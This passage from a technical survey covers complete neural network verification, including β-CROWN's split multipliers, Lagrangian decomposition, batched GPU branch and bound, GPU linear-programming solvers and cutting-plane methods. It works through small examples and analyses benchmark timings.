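The advantage over the LP also applies mainly at the start of the search. Wang and colleagues found it too slow to recompute the intermediate bounds for every subproblem, so they compute them once, before the first split, and afterwards update only the bounds of neurons that have been split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes the same practice in later verifiers, and gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, for which repeating the propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Deeper in the tree, the verifier therefore approximates an LP whose intermediate bounds mostly come from the original problem.

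### What plain bound propagation loses at a split

When the verifier splits a ReLU, plain bound propagation treats the neuron as stable in each case but does not enforce the condition that defines that case. The bound for the "active" case therefore still covers inputs at which the neuron is inactive.

Xu and colleagues prove that this makes branch and bound incomplete, using a network with two identical neurons:

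f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The output is always zero, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems. If both are active, f = x − x = 0, and if both are inactive, f = 0. If only the first is active, plain bound propagation uses f = x, and if only the second is active, it uses f = −x. Both expressions have a minimum of −1. No input except the boundary point x = 0 belongs to either of these mixed cases, but the verifier cannot detect this. It has no neurons left to split, so its overall lower bound stays at −1 however long it runs.

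Xu and colleagues' second theorem shows that branch and bound with bound propagation is complete if a linear program (LP) checks the feasibility of every subproblem that has no unstable neurons left. In such a subproblem the network is linear, so the split conditions are linear inequalities on the input, and an LP solver can determine whether any input satisfies them all. They kept the LP solver for this check but started it only when 12,000 unresolved subproblems had accumulated.

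This restores completeness but leaves a more common problem. Even when a subproblem does contain inputs, ignoring the split conditions makes its bound looser than the LP's, so the verifier makes unnecessary splits.

### Multipliers for the splits

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, puts the split conditions into the backward pass. Suppose the pass has reached the inputs z of a ReLU layer and has the lower bound

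f ≥ r·z + d,

where r is a row of coefficients. For each split neuron j, let sⱼ = −1 if the split makes it active (zⱼ ≥ 0) and sⱼ = +1 if the split makes it inactive (zⱼ ≤ 0). Every input that belongs to the subproblem then satisfies sⱼzⱼ ≤ 0. If βⱼ is zero or positive, the product βⱼsⱼzⱼ is zero or negative, so adding it can only lower the right-hand side and the bound remains valid. The pass replaces rⱼ with rⱼ + βⱼsⱼ and continues to the previous layer as before. It does the same at every layer that contains split neurons.

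At the network's input, the result is linear in x:

f(x) ≥ (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c.

Here a and c are the coefficients and constant that the pass would give without multipliers, while P and q record how each multiplier changes them. If the region is a box of radius ε around x₀, the worst input gives

g(α, β) = a·x₀ + c + (Pᵀx₀ + q)·β − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The verifier raises g by gradient ascent, keeping every α between 0 and 1 and every β at or above zero. With β = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary CROWN bound. The extra term at each ReLU layer takes little work, so a pass has the same order of complexity as before.

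In the example with two identical neurons, when the first is inactive and the second is active, the multipliers change the coefficient of x from −1 to −1 + β₁ − β₂. The minimum over the box is then −|−1 + β₁ − β₂|. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 raises this minimum from −1 to 0, which proves f ≥ 0 in this case. The other mixed case works the same way.

Splits can also contradict each other. Suppose one requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x ≤ −0.5. The added terms are β₁(0.5 − x) and β₂(x + 0.5), and if both multipliers equal β, these sum to β. The lower bound rises without limit as β grows, and the verifier discards the subproblem as soon as the bound passes zero. A few gradient steps may not raise the bound that far, in which case the verifier wastes some splits but proves nothing false.

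Wang and colleagues prove that, with the intermediate bounds fixed, the best α and β give the exact optimum of the LP relaxation with its split constraints. They also prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete without an LP solver. Once every unstable neuron is split, no slopes remain to tune and g is concave in β, so gradient ascent with a suitable choice of step size converges to the subproblem's exact minimum. In practice, a verifier usually finishes or runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron.

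### Lagrangian decomposition

A group mostly at Oxford found another way to compute bounds on a GPU. Bunel and several co-authors published the method, Lagrangian decomposition, in 2020, and De Palma and colleagues built it into a verifier called BaDNB in 2021. The method keeps the LP relaxation but splits it by layer. Each layer can be optimised separately with a closed formula, but the full problem is hard because the output of one layer must equal the input of the next. Lagrangian decomposition lets the two differ and attaches a multiplier to the difference. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and gradient-type steps on the multipliers raise that bound towards the LP optimum.

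The method's operations resemble ordinary forward and backward passes through the network, so it can use the structure of convolutions and run in parallel. De Palma and colleagues report solving several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU and cutting average verification time by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers.

Both routes work on a dual form of the problem, give valid bounds at every step, and have the same LP optimum as their limit when the intermediate bounds are fixed. Wang and colleagues object that the decomposition typically needs hundreds of steps to come close to the LP solution and cannot easily tune the intermediate bounds at the same time. Their own method competes with it, but BaDNB does process far fewer subproblems per second in the benchmark below.

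### How β-CROWN performed

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks from an earlier verification competition: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756). For each network, they tried to verify 100 properties, each stating that one particular wrong label could not overtake the correct one within a given perturbation radius. The time limit was one hour per property. β-CROWN ran on one Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU and one CPU. The table gives average times, with the share of properties that timed out in brackets. BaBSR is the name of both a verifier and its rule for choosing which neuron to split. FSB (filtered smart branching) is a newer rule that tests a few candidates by bounding them.

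| Verifier | Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | LP solver | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Fast and Complete | Tuned α | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB (FSB rule) | Lagrangian decomposition | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR rule | Tuned α and β | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB rule | Tuned α and β | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

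With the same splitting rule as BaBSR, β-CROWN was 10 times faster on Base, 24 times on Wide and about 450 times on Deep. With FSB it was about twice as fast as BaDNB, which also uses FSB. These ratios are approximate because the times for the other verifiers come from their developers, who used different computers. The averages also include timeouts, so they overstate how long the easier problems took. On Base, the 3% of properties that timed out account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average.

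In a second test, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of β by running their own program with and without the multipliers on the seven networks described earlier, with a three-minute limit. With β, the program verified more images on six networks and the same number on the seventh. The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 network, where the share of images verified rose from 33% to 41.5%. Since both versions used the same code, this is better evidence for the value of β than the comparison with Fast and Complete in the table.

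The MNIST network in that set also allows a comparison between many fast bounds and one slow bound. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, a tighter and much slower kind of relaxation, had verified 43.4% of the images and reportedly took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN verified 70.5%, averaging 21 seconds per image. No sound verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, because attacks had found violations for the remaining images.

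### Linear-programming solvers on GPUs

GPU solvers for general linear programs have since improved greatly. Most derive from PDLP. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) contrasts PDLP with the classical simplex and interior-point solvers. PDLP alternates gradient steps on a candidate solution and a set of multipliers. Each step needs only products with the constraint matrix and its transpose, which suits a GPU. In *H-PDLP* (2026), a solver of this family solved all 383 problems in a general benchmark set to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, with a mean time of under 2 seconds.

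The closest test to verification is in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026), where many related linear programs are solved together by stacking their candidate solutions as the columns of one matrix. On one test problem, the matrix products took the same time for 512 columns as for 32. Blin and colleagues also applied the solver to linear programs from neural network verification, minimising and maximising each variable. For a ReLU network, this gives the tightest intermediate bounds that the relaxation allows. The GPU solver was on average 25.7 times faster than Gurobi's simplex solver, which handled the programs one after another. Blin and colleagues equate this to about 26 CPU cores working perfectly in parallel.

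That is a real gain over the old method, but they did not compare the solver with bound propagation, and they tested only the step before any splitting. Accuracy is also harder to guarantee. *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (2026) notes that when there are several constraints, first-order methods typically violate some of them slightly, so their results must be repaired before they count as valid bounds. Blin and colleagues set a stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and loosened every bound by a small safety margin. In bound propagation, α and β need only stay within their ranges, which is easy to enforce.

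Zhou and colleagues compared Gurobi with a specialised GPU routine that adjusts one multiplier at a time. Even when they stopped Gurobi after 10 simplex iterations, it took 2.47 seconds per round, about 880 times as long as the GPU routine's 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy. The comparison did not cover PDLP-type solvers.

A general GPU solver could still be useful in verification, for example for constraints that bound propagation handles badly. But with the same intermediate bounds and constraints, it cannot give a tighter result than fully tuned α and β, because both methods have the same optimum. To be worth using there, it would have to be faster, and nobody has yet shown that it is. *B³-PWL* (2026) describes GPU branch and bound as particularly successful in neural network verification, and GPU use in exact LP-based branch and bound for other problems as more limited.

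### The algorithm's share and the machine's

Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN without a GPU, so the speed-up from the method can be estimated separately from the speed-up from the hardware. The rates below, in subproblems per second, are the average number of subproblems divided by the average running time.

| Method and hardware | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver (BaBSR) | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
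| β-CROWN, one CPU core | 32 | 15 | 0.87 |
| β-CROWN, 16 CPU cores | 46 | 24 | 0.94 |
| β-CROWN, one GPU | 1,759 | 1,493 | 7.2 |

Replacing the LP solver raised the rate about 73-fold on Base and 55-fold on Wide, using a single core. Moving from that core to the GPU raised it another 56-fold and 97-fold. The two changes contributed factors of similar size and together multiplied the rate by roughly 4,000 to 5,000. The gain from replacing the solver is less certain, because BaBSR ran on a different computer and used a different splitting rule. The gain from the GPU depends on how well the program uses a CPU. Sixteen cores were barely faster than one, which Wang and colleagues suspect is a limitation of PyTorch.

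On Deep, the GPU was only 8 times faster than one core. The average property there needed just 41 subproblems, so the GPU had little to process in parallel.

The GPU's higher speed led to few additional solved properties. On Base, it processed subproblems 56 times as fast as one CPU core but solved 97 of the 100 properties instead of 96. On Wide, it solved 98 instead of 96. Most of the properties the CPU left unsolved were probably far out of its reach, as one would expect if the number of subproblems grows exponentially. On the properties that both versions could solve, the GPU mainly saved time. After subtracting an hour for each timeout, the average time on Base was about 105 seconds for the CPU and 10 for the GPU.

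An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that using a GPU would have helped little without tighter bounds. They switched off parts of their verifier and compared each version with BaBSR on five sets of properties. With untuned slopes, the verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR on all five, even though it bounded subproblems in batches on a GPU. With tuned slopes, it was 2 to 10 times faster than BaBSR when it made one split at a time, and 4.5 to 44 times faster when it worked in batches. The untuned bounds were so loose that splitting many subproblems at once hardly improved the overall bound.

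## Branch and bound run in batches

A GPU speeds up branch and bound only if the search has many subproblems ready at once. In the standard loop, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, the verifier takes only one subproblem at a time from a list, splits it, bounds each piece in turn, and puts back the pieces it could not prove. This barely slows an LP-based verifier, because its solver handles one program at a time anyway. Xu and colleagues rewrote the loop so that every round processes a batch of subproblems.

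### The batched loop

The verifier keeps a pool of subproblems that it has not yet proved. At first the pool holds only the original problem, which the verifier bounds with 100 gradient steps on the slopes α. If that bound is inconclusive, it repeats the following round:

1. Take up to n subproblems out of the pool.
2. Choose one unstable ReLU in each and split on it, which gives up to 2n children. Each subproblem can split on a different neuron.
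3. Bound all the children in one GPU pass, with 10 gradient steps that end early if the bound passes zero or stops improving.
4. Discard the children whose lower bound is at least zero and return the others to the pool.
5. Take the lowest bound in the pool as the new lower bound for the original problem. Stop if the pool is empty or if a subproblem reveals a violation.

One pass can bound all the child subproblems because they differ only in their slopes, their neuron bounds and the ReLUs that the verifier has fixed.

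This verifier calls the LP solver, a slow last resort, only once the pool exceeds 12,000 subproblems. BaBSR handled about one subproblem per second on the easier Base properties. At that rate, 12,000 linear programs would take over three hours, but the time limit was one hour. Xu and colleagues therefore had the solver try a subproblem's parent whenever it proves the subproblem or finds it empty. If the parent also passes, the verifier discards every subproblem below it.

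### Two splits, three leaves

As a minimal example of the loop, suppose we want to prove that z ≤ 2, where z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs are between −1 and 1. The linear upper bound on z is 3, and its true maximum is 2.

In the first round the pool holds one problem, and the verifier splits on y₁:

- If y₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero, so z ≤ y₂/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The verifier discards this child.
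- If y₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU copies its input, so z ≤ y₁ + y₂/2 + 1 = 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1. This reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the child goes back into the pool.

In the second round the verifier splits the remaining subproblem on y₂. If y₂ ≥ 0, then z = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. If y₂ ≤ 0, then z = y₁ ≤ 2. The pool is now empty, and the three leaves together prove the property.

The search bounded four children in two rounds, two at a time. A GPU with room for 800 children would have needed the same two rounds, because the second subproblem did not exist until the first round had finished.

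### What a batch of n can gain

Xu and colleagues say that a batch of size n can make the search up to n times faster. Using the whole batch on a single leaf deepens the tree there by log₂ n levels. They chose n to fill the GPU's memory, which gave 400 for Base (8.6 levels) and 200 for Wide and Deep (7.6 levels).

Batching gives the full n-fold reduction in rounds only once the pool holds at least n subproblems. A balanced tree with 12 splits on every branch has 4,095 splits in all, which take 4,095 rounds if each round splits one subproblem. With n = 400 they take 18 rounds, about 230 times fewer. The first nine rounds build the pool up from 1 subproblem to 512, and the other nine make the remaining 3,584 splits. In a balanced tree with 8 splits on every branch, or 255 in all, the pool never reaches 400. The search takes 8 rounds, which is 32 times fewer than 255, and a larger GPU would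 not reduce that number.

### Rate gained, tree lost

Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with BaBSR on the Base, Wide and Deep networks. Both ran on one core of an Intel i7-7700K, and the new verifier also used an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. Both followed the BaBSR rule in choosing which neurons to split, so the comparison is between their bounding and batching methods. For Base, the benchmark labels a property Easy if BaBSR needed under 800 seconds, Medium if it needed 800 to 2,400, and Hard if it needed longer.

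The table gives average times and average numbers of subproblems (the paper calls them branches), with the share of timeouts in brackets. The last three columns are ratios of the GPU verifier to BaBSR. The speed-up is the gain in rate divided by the growth of the tree.

| Set | BaBSR | GPU verifier | Subproblems per second | Tree size | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Easy | 522 s, 585 (0%) | 11.9 s, 2,589 (0%) | × 195 | × 4.4 | 44 |
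| Base, Medium | 1,335 s, 1,471 (0%) | 42.0 s, 9,233 (0%) | × 199 | × 6.3 | 32 |
| Base, Hard | 2,875 s, 1,843 (35.2%) | 634 s, 96,755 (13.0%) | × 238 | × 52 | 4.5 |
| Wide | 3,326 s, 455 (50.3%) | 375 s, 53,481 (8.5%) | × 1,042 | × 118 | 8.9 |
| Deep | 2,855 s, 365 (54.0%) | 81.6 s, 1,439 (1.6%) | × 138 | × 3.9 | 35 |

On Base-Hard, the GPU verifier bounded about 240 times as many subproblems per second but explored about 50 times as many in total, so the average time fell by a factor of only 4.5. Because of the timeouts, these figures are not reliable evidence that looser bounds cancel nearly all of the GPU's speed advantage on hard problems.

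When a run times out, its subproblem count covers only the part of the tree explored within the hour. If both verifiers time out on the same property, then at their average rates BaBSR will have processed about 2,300 subproblems and the GPU verifier about 550,000. The tree appears 238 times larger and the speed-up is exactly 1, regardless of how large the completed trees would have been. Every shared timeout therefore raises the apparent growth of the tree and lowers the apparent speed-up. On Base-Hard, the 13% of properties that timed out account for 468 seconds of the GPU verifier's 634-second average, if each counts as a full hour.

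Neither verifier timed out on Easy or Medium, so the ratios there are more reliable. The GPU verifier's trees were 4.4 times larger than BaBSR's on Easy and 6.3 times larger on Medium. Some growth is expected because the GPU verifier took only 10 gradient steps per child and its bounds ignored the split conditions, which β multipliers later accounted for. A 200-fold gain in rate more than makes up for trees of that size.

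Subtracting an hour for every timeout gives a rough correction for the other sets. On Base-Hard, BaBSR then averages 2,481 seconds per solved property and the GPU verifier averages 191, a ratio of 13 instead of 4.5. The ratio rises from 9 to about 40 on Wide and from 35 to about 80 on Deep. These figures probably still understate the speedup, because the GPU verifier's average includes harder properties that BaBSR never solved.

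Wide has about twice as many ReLUs as Base. BaBSR took 1.6 seconds per subproblem on Base-Hard and 7.3 on Wide, while the GPU verifier slowed only from 153 subproblems per second to 143. On Deep, the GPU verifier processed only 18 per second, although Deep has just 18% more ReLUs than Base. Deep's extra layers lengthen the chain of products the GPU must process in sequence, and its search trees are small enough to leave many batches partly empty.

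GNN-online, which uses a graph neural network to choose the splits, was a better LP-based verifier than BaBSR. On Easy it needed about half as many subproblems (269) and took 207 seconds. The new GPU verifier was 17 times faster than GNN-online on Easy, 15 times on Medium, 2 times on Hard, 4 times on Wide and 23 times on Deep. On Base, the new verifier performed about the same as the other GPU verifier in the test, an early version of Lagrangian decomposition. The two took 628 and 634 seconds on Hard, with nearly the same number of subproblems. On Deep the new verifier was 2.8 times faster.

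### One subproblem at a time on the same GPU

The 200-fold gain in rate combines the effects of three changes. Bound propagation replaced the LP solver, the arithmetic moved to a GPU, and the verifier bounded subproblems in batches. To isolate the effect of batching, Xu and colleagues ran their verifier on the same GPU with a batch size of 1.

| Set | BaBSR | GPU, batch size 1 | GPU, full batches | Gain before batching | Gain from batching |
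|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Easy | 522 s | 94 s | 11.9 s | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Base, Medium | 1,335 s | 362 s | 42.0 s | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Base, Hard | 2,875 s | 1,384 s | 634 s | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wide | 3,326 s | 737 s | 375 s | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 287 s | 81.6 s | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Batching reduced the average time by a factor of 2 to 9. The low speedups for Hard and Wide are again difficult to interpret, because a property that times out both with and without batching counts as 3,600 seconds in each average.

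If batching did not change the size of the trees, the verifier bounded about 26 subproblems per second at batch size 1 on Easy and Medium, compared with 1.1 for BaBSR. The 200-fold gain in rate would then consist of a factor of roughly 25 before batching and a factor of 8 from batching. The rate at batch size 1 is close to the 32 per second that β-CROWN reached on Base with one CPU core. This comparison is rough because the programs, computers and sets of properties differ, but it suggests that a GPU handling one subproblem at a time is hardly faster than a CPU core on a network with 3,172 ReLUs, whose matrices are too small to keep the GPU busy.

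The 8-fold speedup is far below the 400-fold speedup that the batch size allows. An average Easy property has about 1,300 splits, which fit into a dozen or so rounds with full batching, so the number of GPU passes should fall about 100-fold. Either each large pass took much longer than a small one, or much of the remaining time went into steps that batching does not shorten, such as the initial bound with its 100 gradient steps. Xu and colleagues do not break the time down, so their data do not show which mattered more.

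### The same program on 1, 2, 4 and 8 CPU cores

Xu and colleagues also ran the verifier without a GPU. Standard linear algebra libraries spread the matrix products over several cores without changes to the program. The verifier ran faster as they went from 1 core to 2, 4 and 8, but the speedup was smaller than the increase in cores, which they attribute to the library and the hardware. On eight cores it was still far slower than on one core with a GPU.

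The gap was widest on the Wide and Deep networks, which is relevant to how running time grows with network size. On a single core, the method was still significantly faster than BaBSR and competitive with GNN-online, which used a GPU in addition to a CPU.

At batch size 1, the verifier still uses the GPU for the matrix products inside each pass, so its advantage over BaBSR combines the effects of the new bounding method and the new hardware. On one CPU core, only the method differs, and the verifier still beat BaBSR, so part of the speed-up does not require parallel hardware.

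### When a batch does unnecessary work

General branch and bound searches for a minimum and can discard any subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the best value found so far. That value improves during the search, so a parallel batch chosen early may include subproblems that a sequential search would have discarded by the time it reached them.

Verification mostly avoids this problem. As Bunel and colleagues note, the verifier only needs to determine whether the minimum is positive, so it can fix the threshold at zero from the start. It then splits a subproblem exactly when the subproblem's own bound is not positive. If the choice of neuron also depends only on the subproblem, every search order produces the same tree, so batching adds no subproblems to the proof of a true property. This argument fails for verifiers that use results from one part of the tree to prune another, since subproblems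 in the same batch cannot use each other's results.

If the property is false, the search can stop at the first violation. Suppose a violation lies 20 splits deep. A sequential search that picks the right child every time finds it in 20 splits. A batched search with n = 400 also needs 20 rounds, but it can make up to 4,911 splits, nearly all of them irrelevant. In practice, the sequential search's choices are rarely that good, and when one is wrong, the extra subproblems in the batch may contain the violation.

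α,β-CROWN also tries to remove false properties before the search begins. Li and colleagues describe its usual order of work for control problems. It first runs a gradient-based attack from many starting points and stops if any of them violates the property. If none does, it computes one set of bounds without splitting, and only if those are inconclusive does it start branch and bound. During the search it keeps looking for violations inside the subproblems.

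Gradient steps can also add extra work. All the children in a batch take their steps together, so a child that the verifier could prove after two steps may stay in the pass for all ten unless the program removes it. Choosing which neuron to split adds more work. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN's default rule as a variant of FSB with an adjustable number of candidates. The rule tests the candidates, keeps one and discards the rest. These tests can also run in batches, and they are worthwhile if the better choice makes the tree smaller.

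Xu and colleagues did not count subproblems at batch size 1, so their experiments do not directly measure the waste from batching. The Easy and Medium trees are 4 to 6 times larger than BaBSR's because of looser bounds and any such waste. Looser bounds are the more likely cause of most of the growth, since the threshold argument applies to true properties.

### When the tree is smaller than the batch

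If the pool holds fewer than n subproblems, the loop takes all of them and runs a smaller batch, which leaves some GPU capacity idle. The average Deep property in the test by Xu and colleagues had 1,439 subproblems, or about 720 splits. Even if the pool doubled every round until it reached 200, the search would need 11 rounds and the average batch would be about one-third full.

Tighter bounds shrink the tree, which reduces the total work but also leaves less of it to do in parallel. On Deep, β-CROWN's trees average 41 subproblems. If the verifier splits one level per round, a tree of that size takes at least five rounds, with about eight children in each, which helps explain the GPU's small advantage there.

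A verifier can fill the batch by expanding one leaf through several levels at once. In the example with z, splitting on y₁ and y₂ together gives four leaves in one round. The sequential version also bounded four children, so this saves a round without bounding more children. Lopsided trees are less favourable. Suppose that for eight levels, each split leaves one child proved and one unproved. Going level by level takes 8 rounds and 16 children, while expanding all eight levels at once takes 1 round and 256 children. Expanding them all at once is faster only if a pass with 256 children takes less than eight times as long as a pass with two. The verifier must also choose neurons for the deeper levels before it has seen any of the children's bounds, and those choices are likely to be worse.

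A batch can also mix subproblems from different conditions. When a property requires several conditions to hold together, α,β-CROWN puts them all on the same stack of subproblems. Robustness for a classifier with ten labels has nine such conditions, one for each wrong label, so the search can start with up to nine subproblems instead of one, which saves about three rounds of building up the pool.

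### Batch sizes in 2026

The batches of 200 and 400 in 2020 were for splits on ReLUs in image classifiers, on a GPU that was already three years old. Li and colleagues' 2026 figure of tens of thousands of simultaneous subproblems is for a search that divides the input region instead of fixing ReLUs. In this search, the verifier takes up to B boxes from a stack, bounds the function on all of them in one pass, and cuts each unproved box in half along one input.

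The verifier can use the linear bound it has just computed to choose which input to cut. It cuts the input with the largest |aᵢ| × wᵢ, where aᵢ is the coefficient of input i and wᵢ is the width of the box in that direction. For z, the bound is x₁ + 2 and both inputs have width 2, so the scores are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Cutting x₁ at zero gives z ≤ 1.33 on the left half and z ≤ 2.67 on the right. Repeatedly cutting the rightmost box gives 2.4, then 2.22, and so on towards 2. The bound never reaches the exact 2 that two ReLU splits gave, because both ReLUs stay unstable in a box of any width.

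Input splitting works best when there are few inputs. A batch of 20,000 boxes can divide a region with 2 inputs into a grid of about 140 by 140. With 5 inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, it allows about 7 intervals per input, and with 12 inputs only 2 or 3. For an image with 784 pixels, it is enough to halve the ranges of 14 pixels once each. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore split ReLUs instead, and the 2026 figure does not mean that their batches are now 50 or 100 times larger than in 2020. The difference in depth is also modest, with 14.3 levels of splitting for a batch of 20,000 and 8.6 for a batch of 400.

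Some current searches are too small to benefit from batches of that size. Akinwande and colleagues verify systems in which a network steers a physical process over many time steps, and their bounds cover all the steps together. They compared two ways of splitting, each with a fixed budget of 96 children. The first divided only the set of starting states, while the second could also divide the possible states at a later step. The first took 86 seconds on a model of a steered vehicle and 2,272 seconds on a six-dimensional attitude-control problem, where each child took roughly 25 seconds. The second took 108 and 2,619 seconds, or 15 to 25% longer, but gave a final set of reachable states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume. With so few children, each slow to bound, the placement of the splits matters more than how many subproblems the GPU could hold.

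## Methods that make the search tree smaller

Several of the methods that developers have added to α,β-CROWN since 2021 reduce the number of subproblems, which a faster GPU leaves unchanged.

### Dividing the tree or shortening it

A balanced tree with 40 splits on every branch has 2^40 leaves, about 1.1 trillion. β-CROWN bounded 1,759 subproblems per second on the Base network with one GPU, and at that rate bounding all the leaves would take about 20 years. A machine 1,000 times faster would need about a week. The original machine would also need about a week if a method reduced the splits on every branch from 40 to 30, because the tree would then have 2^30 leaves, about 1.1 billion.

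A machine that is 1,000 times faster and a method that removes a quarter of the splits save about the same amount of time only when every branch has 40 splits. With 80 splits, the faster machine still divides the time by 1,000, while the method divides it by 2^20, about a million. With 8 splits, the method divides the time by only 4.

A method that removes a fixed number of splits along each path, rather than a fixed share, speeds up verification by a constant factor, as a faster machine would. Removing 5 splits makes any balanced tree 32 times smaller. Published tests seldom separate the two cases, because they usually report average tree sizes for one benchmark at a time. Their results can still be put on a common scale, since an r-fold reduction equals log₂ r levels of a balanced tree. Moving β-CROWN from one CPU core to a GPU made it 56 times faster on Base, which is equivalent to removing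 5.8 levels.

These methods also add work to each subproblem, so they reduce the running time only if the tree shrinks by a larger factor than the work per subproblem grows.

### Choosing the neuron to split

Some splits tighten the bound much more than others. BaBSR scores every unstable neuron using information already computed during the search, whereas FSB also computes bounds for a few candidates.

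*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports benchmark results for two verifiers based on Lagrangian decomposition, one that branches with BaBSR and another, BaDNB, that branches with FSB. BaDNB's search trees were 5 times smaller on Base, 7 times on Wide and 35 times on Deep, and it ran 2.6, 3 and 25 times faster, respectively. BaDNB is a later program, so changes other than the branching rule may account for part of the gain.

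### Cuts from a mixed-integer solver

For the earlier example y = 0.25 + ReLU(s + 1) − ReLU(s), with s between −2 and 2, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of only −0.25. Adding the inequality ReLU(s) ≤ ReLU(s + 1), which always holds, raises the bound to 0.25 and proves the property without a split. Such an extra linear inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut.

MN-BaB, a GPU verifier from 2022, adds inequalities that link a few neurons in the same layer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with β-CROWN on four CIFAR-10 networks. MN-BaB verified fewer images on three of them and the same number on the fourth, and it took 6 to 12 times as long per image on three of the four. The comparison did not include tree sizes, but any reduction was too small to offset the extra computation.

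GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, accepts cuts that link any neurons in any layers. It also allows cuts on the ReLU indicators. An indicator p is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output v, the constraints are

v ≤ u·p and v ≤ z − l(1 − p).

If p must be 0 or 1, these constraints, together with v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, describe the ReLU exactly. The result is a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Letting p take any value from 0 to 1 gives the triangle again. A useful cut rules out some fractional values but no true solutions.

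General-purpose MIP solvers are good at finding such cuts, so GCP-CROWN uses one alongside the GPU:

1. The main program starts branch and bound on the GPU.
2. Separate CPU processes run the commercial solver CPLEX on the original problem, one for each wrong label. CPLEX has its branching switched off and only looks for cuts.
3. In every round, the main program collects any new cuts and adds them to the backward pass. Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier, which gradient ascent tunes along with α.

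The cuts hold for the original problem, so they are valid in every subproblem. Until CPLEX finds one, the program runs as ordinary β-CROWN.

The table gives the average number of subproblems and average time over 100 properties per network, with timeouts in brackets. The middle column shows results for Gurobi, run as a complete MIP solver with its own cuts and branching, using tight intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

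| Network | β-CROWN | Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 208,018; 118 s (3%) | 8,523; 336 s (3%) | 2,581; 4.1 s (0%) |
| Wide | 116,913; 78 s (2%) | 2,030; 204 s (0%) | 2,095; 3.0 s (0%) |
| Deep | 41; 5.7 s (0%) | 1,364; 77 s (0%) | 111; 3.9 s (0%) |

On Base, GCP-CROWN shrank β-CROWN's tree 81-fold, or by 6.3 levels, slightly more than the gain from the GPU. Most of that drop comes from the three properties on which β-CROWN timed out. If β-CROWN bounded subproblems at its average rate on those three, they account for about 190,000 of its 208,018 subproblems. The remaining 18,000 are still 7 times as many as GCP-CROWN needed for all 100 properties.

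GCP-CROWN bounded about 630 subproblems per second on Base, roughly a third of β-CROWN's rate. Part of that slowdown is start-up time, which takes up a larger share of a four-second run than of a longer one. On Deep, the tree grew from 41 subproblems to 111. Searches that short may end before CPLEX finds any useful cuts, but that would not explain why the tree grew.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 39 hard properties from the oval21 benchmark. Each received 1,683 cuts on average. The cuts raised the average lower bound of the original problem from −2.54 to about −2.03, and 4 of the 39 properties needed no splits. Of the 65,647 cuts, 65,301 linked several layers, which the single-layer inequalities in MN-BaB cannot do.

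The solver becomes the bottleneck on larger networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that MIP cuts do not scale to CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. In their tests, GCP-CROWN proved 119 and 134 properties on the two 2024 benchmarks, and β-CROWN proved 119 and 135.

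### Cuts from subproblems already proved

BICCOS, the method of Zhou, Brix and colleagues, derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already proved. In the earlier example, z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The property is z ≤ 2, but the linear relaxation gives only z ≤ 3. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which both neurons are active. Any violation must then have at most one active neuron, which gives the cut p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Each ReLU output is at most 2p, so z ≤ 2p₁ + 2p₂ ≤ 2, which proves the property without further branching.

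In general, the cut from a proved subproblem adds up the indicators of the neurons fixed as active, subtracts those of the neurons fixed as inactive, and requires the result to be at most the number fixed as active minus 1.

A cut in this form does not help the tree that produced it, because every other subproblem in that tree differs from the proved one in at least one split and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS addresses this in two ways.

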